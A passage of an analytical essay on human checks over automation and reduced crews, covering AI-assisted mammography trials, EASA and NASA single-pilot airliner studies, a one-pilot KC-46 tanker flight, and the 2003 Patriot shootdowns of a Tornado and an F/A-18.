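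In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, if not more. Researchers also tested the software as a third reader, with its results hidden from the two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that examinations with high AI scores went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and that this worked better than two radiologists alone. Hiding the scores kept the radiologists' readings independent of the software. In MASAI, researchers gave up this advantage so that the software could help radiologists while they read. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) cautions that such gains depend on the particular AI tool and how it fits into the screening process.

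### What combat lacks

The Swedish researchers could count mistakes because follow-up tests showed which suspicious images were cancer, and many of the missed cancers came to light within two years. But after an air strike, investigators may never establish who was in a building, and a threat that the software overlooked may leave no record. Commanders can measure how many recommendations their staff process in a day far more easily than how many were correct. They could cut staff and still process as many recommendations as before, without learning whether errors had increased.

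Screening data are also fairly stable. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists four sites in one part of Sweden, all within the same national programme. Tumours vary, but they don't change their appearance to deceive the software, whereas an enemy can use decoys, copy civilian behaviour or jam a sensor. An aid that performed well last month may therefore perform badly today, and two operators who learned to trust it under the old conditions may make the same mistake.

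Radiologists also have time. They can look at a mammogram again, and a suspicious reading leads to more tests before anyone operates, so most false alarms end in worry and an extra appointment. Someone defending a ship may have only seconds to decide, and mistakenly shooting down an airliner can't be undone.

MASAI reduced the number of readings but kept a second radiologist for the examinations with the highest risk scores. An armed force that removes a post altogether may have nobody left to review a doubtful case. Referral also depends on the software scoring risk correctly. A cancer with a low score gets only one reader, and a military aid that reports high confidence in a wrong target identification would likewise give the operator no reason to call a colleague.

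These differences are in the kind of work people do, not in whether they serve in the military. Analysts who compare satellite images of a shipyard over several weeks have time to look again and may later learn whether they were right, so the Swedish results are more relevant to them than to the crew of a missile battery.

### What else a colleague supplies

Removing a colleague lets through fewer extra errors than the independence calculation implies if that colleague was not an independent check. In the opening example, one person misses 20 of 100 errors and two independent people miss 4, so removing one lets 16 more through. If the second person looked only half the time, the pair already missed 12, and removing the second lets 8 more through. In the chemical-plant experiment, a single person covered 112 diagnoses and a pair covered 125. The gap was this small partly because people checked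 more when they knew that nobody else would.

But neither that experiment nor the simulated cockpit study reproduced what happens when an employer cuts a post. The solo pilots did not have to do the co-pilot's multiplication, and the solo plant operators had the same other tasks as each member of a pair. In a real crew, somebody has to take over the departing colleague's work unless the organisation automates or abandons it. The remaining person may then be too busy to do the extra checking that people working alone did in the experiment. These comparisons therefore probably understate the harm of losing the colleague.

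The experiments also left out much of what a colleague contributes. Both people used the same displays, and in the chemical plant experiment they could not talk. A real colleague, such as the second airline pilot, may have heard a radio call the first person missed, may know the equipment better or may be willing to question a decision. Crews don't always use this help. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe how, after accidents that investigators had blamed on the crew, aviation developed crew resource management, which trains pilots to draw on their teammates' opinions and particular abilities.

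A colleague can also take over the watch, which matters even if the two people would make exactly the same errors when rested.

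## Flying airliners with one pilot

Airlines have reduced their cockpit crews several times, and flying became safer over the same decades. In the late 1940s, a long-haul airliner typically carried two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Most airliners built since the 1980s need only two pilots. Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise, and have studied flying with only one pilot on board.

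### From five to two

Radio operators left the cockpit when long-range voice radio let pilots talk to controllers directly. In the 1960s and 1970s, Doppler radar and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's movements, replaced the navigator. The flight engineer managed engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Jet engines needed less adjustment than piston engines, and computers later took over most of the routine work and alerted the pilots to faults. When Boeing redesigned the 747 for two pilots in the 1980s, it cut the cockpit's lights, gauges and switches from 971 to 365.

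Pilots' unions fought the last of these cuts. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, wanted a third crew member on new jets such as the Boeing 757 and 767. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size, and the union agreed to accept its findings. The task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that adding a third person was not justified on safety grounds. It could draw on experience with smaller jets, which two-pilot crews had been flying since the 1960s.

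Accidents did not rise as feared. The rate of fatal accidents fell steeply over the following decades, but this was partly due to better engines, simulators and collision warnings, so it does not show that two people are safer than three. The cut did no visible harm partly because designers had already removed most of the flight engineer's work. The US Navy removed much less work before it shrank its crews under optimal manning. Each earlier cut in airline crews also left two people who could fly the aircraft and check each other. Cutting from two pilots to one would remove that check, so the earlier successes are weak evidence that it would be safe.

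### The two proposals

Under the first proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. According to Zon and Roelen (2025) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, the aim is to use fewer pilots on long-haul flights. The longest flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns sleeping. Legal limits on working hours determine whether airlines could do without these extra pilots. Zon and Roelen assumed that the limits would stay the same, so they expected costs for new equipment and training but no savings.

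The second proposal, single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Small turboprops can already fly commercially with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because a crash kills fewer people.

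Airline pilots already spend short periods alone, for instance when a colleague goes to the toilet. EU guidance also lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. That leaves the other pilot working alone for up to 65 minutes, compared with the 150 minutes that the European researchers assumed for solo cruise.

### What the second pilot does

On an ordinary flight, one pilot flies or manages the autopilot while the other monitors, talks to controllers and reads checklists. If one sets the wrong altitude, the other may notice. The laboratory results on pairs suggest that this check is less reliable than it seems, but a lone pilot has no such check. The second pilot also helps when the workload is heaviest. In an engine fire, one pilot can control the aircraft while the other works through the checklist.

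The second pilot can also take over if the other is incapacitated. In October 2024 the captain of a Turkish Airlines flight from Seattle to Istanbul collapsed and died, and the remaining pilots landed in New York. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident data from the 1980s. On charters and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 recorded cases. These are counts, not rates, and accident data may leave out lone pilots who fell ill but landed.

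Aviation doctors use a "1 per cent rule" to decide who is fit to fly, and the rule depends heavily on having a second pilot. A pilot with a 1 per cent chance of sudden incapacitation in a year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any given hour. If a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a slow handover could cause a crash, and the second pilot fails to take over in one of every hundred incapacitations during that time, incapacitation causes about one crash in a billion flying hours. With only one pilot aboard, incapacitation at any point in the flight is likely to be fatal unless the aircraft can land itself or someone can land it remotely. To keep the risk at one in a billion, that backup could fail no more than once in a thousand cases. The requirement is much less strict for solo cruise, because both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

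Partial incapacitation is harder to measure and seems to be far more common. In a survey for the European project, 4,161 pilots gave information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and Roelen and van Droogenbroeck assume the answers include severe tiredness. A tired pilot can often carry on safely with a colleague's help, so these cases are much less serious than a collapse.

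### NASA's comparison

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration compared crew sizes in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Over two days, 18 crews flew normal flights and dealt with failures, including a loss of airspeed readings. Sometimes both pilots stayed at the controls throughout. In the reduced-crew condition, one pilot rested during cruise but could return. In the single-pilot condition, one pilot flew alone.

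Bailey, Kramer and colleagues reported in 2017 that workload was significantly higher with one pilot than with two, and that pilots rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. The pilots still overcame the failures in every crew arrangement, in a cockpit that Boeing had designed for two people.

This is good evidence that a trained pilot can often cope alone with a serious failure. But 18 crews are too few to measure a small risk of disaster. If lone pilots crashed in one of every 50 emergencies of a given kind, all 18 attempts would still end safely about 70 per cent of the time. The higher workload also leaves a lone pilot less capacity for a second problem.

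### Alone in an A350

In 2022 EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both proposals. The group, which included the German Aerospace Centre, reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. It then examined what would change with one pilot at the controls during the events a crew may face, from a routine radio call to a hijacking.

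In the first experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. When called, the captain returned within two or three minutes but had to watch without acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The rule was meant to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, although none of the captains had slept.

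On one simulated flight, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal, lost consciousness, recovered and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until the heart attack, when a diversion had become unavoidable. Those who called early tended to have less work later. Some pilots said they would have waited longer on a real flight, and almost all mentioned social pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason, so a sleeping second pilot is less available than the procedure assumes.

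On the other flight, one hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic, and a second failed just as the captain sat down. The lone pilots rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 on the medical flight. Two pilots gave the maximum of 10 and two gave zero. All nine followed the aircraft's electronic checklist correctly and switched off the right pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot, but an alarm sounded and he promptly re-engaged it. Several pilots credited the A350's automation and said the same failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

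Choosing where to land caused more trouble. In 8 of the 18 flights, the lone pilot picked a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One choice was plainly wrong, because the pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He found the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain.

The other three changes are weaker evidence for the value of a second opinion. In two of them, crews with two failed hydraulic systems chose to continue to London, about an hour further away. They had calculated that they needed a longer runway, apparently because they left out the braking effect of the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. The researchers could not establish whether this was a mistake or deliberate caution. In the third, a captain on another medical flight had also first chosen Lisbon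 after missing a notice about the airport. Since no crew flew either scenario with two pilots throughout, the experiment cannot show whether lone pilots made more mistakes than a normal crew would have.

Captains broke the waiting rule in 11 of the 18 flights by helping with calculations, entering data or joining in decisions, which shows how hard the rule is to follow. Some pilots wanted the returning captain to judge when he was fit to act. That was reasonable for captains who had been awake all along, but Zon and Roelen warn that people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

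### Asleep in an A320

The second experiment included real sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) had hoped to test ten crews twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator, but in ten months they recruited only five crews and tested each once. Pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep, and the simulated flight began at six. The first officer slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew.

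The rest period lasted the planned two and a half hours for two crews. For the other three, controllers announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two crews faced the same fire long after their first officers had woken. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each action.

| | Planned rest, 2 crews | Interrupted rest, 3 crews |
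|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Interrupted crews carried out the urgent actions almost as fast as the other crews. They took longer to clear the warning, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent. In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act after waking, so the captain had to do both jobs, which he managed with more effort.

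These results are encouraging about speed, but the test was mild. The interrupted first officers whose sleep was recorded had woken from light sleep, and grogginess is usually worse after deep sleep or in the middle of the night. Grogginess also tends to harm accuracy more than speed. The researchers had too few crews to analyse the choice of diversion airport, which depends more on judgment than the fire drill does.

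The captain who had stayed awake may have been the greater concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and their boredom rose as the rest period went on. This fits the research on the vigilance decrement, but no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effects of a short night and a long spell at the controls. The captains also could not eat or drink coffee as they normally would, and some moved about or called the cabin less than they wanted to because they feared waking their colleague.

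### Hazards and remedies

Zon and Roelen considered remedies for each hazard. Without a colleague to notice that the pilot is ill, the aircraft needs a way to detect incapacitation. In a simulation published in 1971, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Cameras can track eyelids and posture, but Zon and Roelen found no instrument that detects every form of impairment, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. A system could prompt the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do. This would detect a collapse but might miss a confused pilot who can still press the button.

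Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, which would also relieve the pilot's boredom. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average. Cabin crew may not recognise subtler problems, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

To address sleep inertia, the study examined briefings, fixed recovery times and displays that summarise what happened during the rest. According to the literature, sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, so a fixed wait may be too short for some pilots and needlessly long for others. Some emergencies allow no wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The researchers expect the aircraft to begin an emergency descent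 by itself, but they could not say whether 15 seconds is enough for someone who has been asleep.

Software can remove some of the extra workload. It can recommend a diversion airport, pass details of a failure to the program that calculates landing distance, and steer away from another aircraft. Pilots in the A350 experiment asked for diversion recommendations as a second opinion. They also wanted clear rules for when to wake the resting pilot, which would make the decision easier and reduce the social pressure.

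Cross-checking proved the hardest function to replace. Software can check predictable actions, such as whether the pilot is shutting down the engine that is on fire. It helps less with unusual decisions, or when it relies on the same false data as the pilot, which may happen if someone transmits fake satellite-navigation signals. A lone pilot can check their own work but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody had yet identified a technical or procedural substitute for the second pilot's check.

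Toilet breaks are another unsolved problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and the planned rest period lasts up to two and a half hours. A lone pilot who cannot wait must wake the other early and may leave a groggy colleague in charge. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

### What "not demonstrated" means

The study concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for solo cruise. EASA accepted the finding but noted that it took present cockpits as the reference and held within the limits of the research. The researchers did not show that solo cruise is unsafe or estimate how many more accidents it would cause.

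They could hardly have done so with 14 crews in two experiments and no normal two-pilot flights for comparison. Manufacturers also gave them no details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. The study therefore tested something close to today's cockpit with one pilot missing, and its results provide little evidence of how well the manufacturers' proposed new equipment would work.

Even so, the finding is a good reason to keep the present rule. Airline accidents are so rare that a plan could double the risk without causing a crash in any simulator study of practical size. A regulator that waited for proof of danger might get it only from accidents. Those who want the change should therefore have to show that it is safe, and they have not yet published enough evidence to do so.

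Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found larger gaps for flights with a single pilot throughout. If the pilot were incapacitated close to the ground, the aircraft would have to detect this almost at once and then complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land. In practice, it would have to be able to fly itself. Some small aircraft already have emergency systems that can land without a pilot. But the human would then mostly monitor a machine that needs no help while staying ready for a sudden decision, an arrangement Bainbridge warned about.

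A pilot on the ground could act as the second crew member. If each flight had its own ground pilot, the airline would save little and crew members would find it harder to communicate. If one ground pilot covered several flights, the airline would need fewer people, but that pilot would face the same long quiet periods and sudden demands as other supervisors of many vehicles. Both arrangements need a radio link that is secure and does not fail. Airlines could instead train flight attendants as backup pilots, but every flight would need one, and they would have to keep up skills they would almost never use.

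### A tanker with one pilot

In October 2022 the US Air Force flew a KC-46 refuelling tanker, a military aircraft based on the Boeing 767, from McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas with one pilot and one boom operator. The normal crew has two pilots. On one flight the crew practised take-offs and landings, and on another they completed a refuelling mission. An instructor pilot was aboard as a safety observer. The boom operator, who steers the refuelling pipe, sat beside the pilot except during refuelling, when the pilot was alone at the front with another aircraft flying a few metres away.

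Air Mobility Command, which runs the tanker fleet, wanted an option for a major war in which it might have to launch aircraft quickly without full crews. Critics replied that the KC-46 needs two pilots for good reason, and feared that an emergency measure could become a routine answer to a pilot shortage. The flights showed that one pilot can complete a planned mission with help from a boom operator. They did not test how often a lone pilot would miss an error or fall ill, because there were so few flights and an instructor was ready to step in.

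The military argument can still be sound in an emergency. If missiles are about to hit an airfield, leaving with one pilot may be safer than waiting for a second, whereas an airline can delay a flight if a pilot is missing.

### Manufacturers, pilots and the regulator

Airbus has been the most visible supporter of solo cruise. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on a version for the A350 that might carry passengers from 2025. In a 2022 presentation that Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite, Airbus set out seven design aims, including managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, limiting errors and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims address most of the hazards in the European study, so the disagreement is largely about whether Airbus can achieve them. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment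 Framework*, a leaflet about the project, described the main European manufacturers as confident that they could meet the safety goal.

Pilots' associations oppose both plans. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots across Europe, argues that commercial pressure led to bad and possibly fatal decisions in the design and certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and warns that a regulator can end up serving the companies it oversees. Pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither side's confidence is enough to show whether the plans are safe. A security objection that does not depend on these interests is that solo cruise would routinely leave one pilot alone in the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard.

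After the 2025 study, the ECA said that the single-pilot airliner had stalled for now, according to FLYER. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend going further. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) linked the pause to opposition from ALPA and other unions, and said that Airbus was expected to continue its research. EASA itself attributed the pause to the study's findings and the need for new cockpits, and said that it had expected the outcome.

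EASA has turned its rulemaking towards what it calls a smart cockpit, which would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. Airlines would first use the new equipment with two pilots aboard, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if experience showed a safety benefit. The flight engineer's post disappeared in a similar way. This approach is useful even if the second pilot stays. With two pilots aboard, airlines can count how often an alertness monitor misses a tired pilot or raises a false alarm, while a colleague can deal with its mistakes. But good results alongside a second pilot would not show that the monitor can replace one, because the colleague may be catching problems that the monitor misses.

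## Stopping an automated engagement in air defence

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two, or 18 per cent, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three aircrew. The count comes from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army psychologist's review of the service's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers. Soldiers were at the consoles both times, but nobody stopped the engagement. The Army had cut Patriot crews' training and experience, but the published findings do not mention any cut in crew size. The shootdowns therefore show how a loss of expertise and time affects a crew's ability to stop an engagement, but not how a smaller crew would affect it.

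### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a group of launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where two people run the air battle. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes their jobs. The tactical control officer identifies objects on the screen and decides whether to engage them. The tactical control assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several vans, and an Air Force authority above it gives or withholds permission to fire.

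An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and starts a track, a running record of the object's position, height and speed. The computer classifies the track by how the object flies, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system also sends a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft with a working transponder replies automatically. If there is no reply, the object may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

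The track appears on a round map display, coloured green for friendly, amber for unknown or red for hostile. The officer can call up its flight history, or ask headquarters or a radar aircraft about it. The table shows what happens next in each mode, with Bertuccelli's approximate times for a crew that does its own check of a ballistic missile.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode | Time |
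|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | Radar and computer | Radar and computer | 20 seconds |
| Identify and decide | Crew checks the track and must approve | System goes ahead unless the crew stops it | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Prepare the launch | System readies a missile after approval | System readies a missile unprompted | 20 seconds |
| Missile in flight | Crew can still abort | Crew can still abort | Depends on range |

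The three timed steps together take 50 to 100 seconds, while an Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for only three or four minutes. These are a student's estimates, not figures from an Army manual, but they show how little time the crew had to check a decision again. In automatic mode, the system does not have to wait for the crew.

Kahn and colleagues explain that identification has its own setting. The crew can assign an identity to each track or let the computer do it. A crew in semi-automatic mode may therefore approve every launch and still rely entirely on the computer's identification.

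*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar tracks, yet its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, a task Hawley considers too fast and complex for semi-automatic mode.

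Automation makes sense against a large attack. If 30 missiles arrive together and the officer needs at least ten seconds to check each one, checking them all takes at least five minutes, which is longer than an Al Samoud's flight. Hawley accepts the need for automation here and warns that crews who interfere too much could be overwhelmed.

The stakes also push crews towards firing. Bertuccelli points out that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten. Suppose a mistaken launch would kill two aircrew and a missed missile 1,000 people. If the crew can only fire or hold fire, firing causes fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. If the missile would kill only ten people, the threshold is 2 in 12, or about 17 per cent. A crew that fires on weak evidence is therefore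 not necessarily careless, but crews can often wait a few seconds for better evidence.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The aircraft did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and its track met every criterion for such a missile. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

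The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a Tornado descending to land fit them. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry judged that they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew lacked most of the evidence that could have exposed the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could have queried the aircraft in an older, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them might not have helped if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so the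 crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them, and the inquiry thought one would have made them more likely to recognise the track as friendly.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 review puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the system was ready to fire. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft, but ten seconds would have allowed little more than reading the screen.

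Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised for generic threats more than for false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification rules, the crew's training and isolation, and the routes that planners had given the aircraft, but crew size was not one of them.

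### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected what it also took to be a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

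Hawley's account in *Patriot Wars* has no such order. In his version, radar interference had created a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile where none existed and found the F/A-18.

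Central Command attributed the firing to a wrong human decision, whereas Hawley's account is that nobody decided to fire. Hawley's version shows how a safeguard can create a new hazard, because the standby rule had turned a routine order to get ready into an order to shoot. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

Both accounts involve more people than the two in a single van, and their agreement made matters worse. If the same interference or software weakness affected both batteries, the second battery's report added little evidence, however convincing it felt, just as a second person reading the same faulty display would add little.

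An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, it said, there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

It is also uncertain which mode each battery was using. Bertuccelli believed that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Ministry of Defence's statement that the Patriot crew "launched the missile" at the Tornado fits their account. If so, requiring a person to approve each launch did not protect the Tornado, because that person had almost nothing to go on except the computer's label.

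### Trained to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, traced the problem to engineers who, long before the war, had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the system. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not account for this. The developers assumed that operators would catch these errors and never tested whether they could.

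Patriot's apparent success in 1991 then made the Army complacent. According to Hawley, the Army began using less experienced crews and training them less. Inexperienced people filled key posts in the vans and at battalion headquarters. Training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", which crews could complete perfectly without learning to question a label. The board considered Patriot too deadly for crews with so little training.

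Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) similarly define "positive human control" as requiring people to decide whether to shoot by thinking the problem through. By that standard, a soldier who presses the button because the screen displays "missile" does not control the weapon. Hawley complains that, in practice, officials treat the requirement as met if there is "a warm body" at the console.

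Hawley has some stake in this explanation because he drafted a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence and failed to persuade the Army. But he wrote it before the Tornado was shot down, so his concern was not hindsight, and the Army's own board also criticised the training. His argument is weaker on what better training would have achieved. An expert crew might have known that a descending aircraft can resemble a missile, and waited, but it would still have lacked the communications equipment and a reply from the Tornado's transponder.

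Patriot crews had not shrunk, but two people may still have been too few. After the war, the Army tested a larger command team, and Hawley took this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. Their work had grown as software upgrades extended the system, which the Army first fielded against aircraft, to new threats and functions.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

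The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, took a more favourable view of Patriot's overall performance, calling the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An analyst quoted by SpaceNews thought that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives.

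Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, however, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Some accounts put the share of engagements at 25 per cent because they include a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery, destroying its radar without injuring anyone. Patriot did not fire in that case, so 18 per cent is the better figure for mistaken launches.

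The Board noted that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, which made even a very accurate classifier hard to trust. A classifier that mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile would have made about four such errors over 41,000 flights. With only nine real missiles, nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. If there had been 90 real missiles and the same air traffic, only about 4 per cent would have been wrong. Automatic firing can therefore be sensible in a heavy attack but reckless when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

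None of these figures measures how well the veto worked, because they leave out the false targets that crews rejected. There seem to have been some, since a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot screens showing incoming missiles that did not exist. The crews' record is much better than two failures suggest if they rejected dozens of these, and worse if they rejected none.

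The Board blamed the shootdowns on poor IFF equipment, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the war. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without much delay. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, said the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the design included broad rules for classifying missiles, which led the system to mistake a Tornado for one.

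### Decisions made years earlier

In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor settles the requirements, designs the system, builds it and then tests it. Soldiers try the product near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive, so an operator who finds a confusing display or an unreliable label may have to keep using it. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.

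Ding's clearest Patriot example is the opposite error, a failure to intercept a real threat. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timing lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Better training in questioning targets would not have helped, since the battery needed a working track to fire at.

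To explain the 2003 shootdowns, Ding points to identification problems that had already appeared in exercises and to a software contract that Raytheon won in 1985. The classification rules fit this argument well, because people wrote them long before the crew saw the Tornado. Other causes fit less well, because a different way of buying Patriot software would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the battery's communications equipment on time. Ding also relies heavily on Hawley for this case, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hawley treats procurement as one problem alongside blind trust and poor training.

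Both explanations shift some blame away from the crew, but they lead to different remedies. If the main problem is procurement, the Army should have experienced operators work with the programmers from the start. If the main problem is a lack of expertise, it should keep trained people in their posts longer. The remedies also depend on each other, since only operators who know the system well can give its designers useful criticism.

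### A full control room on the Vincennes

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and several trained people in its control room shared the work of identifying aircraft. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might.

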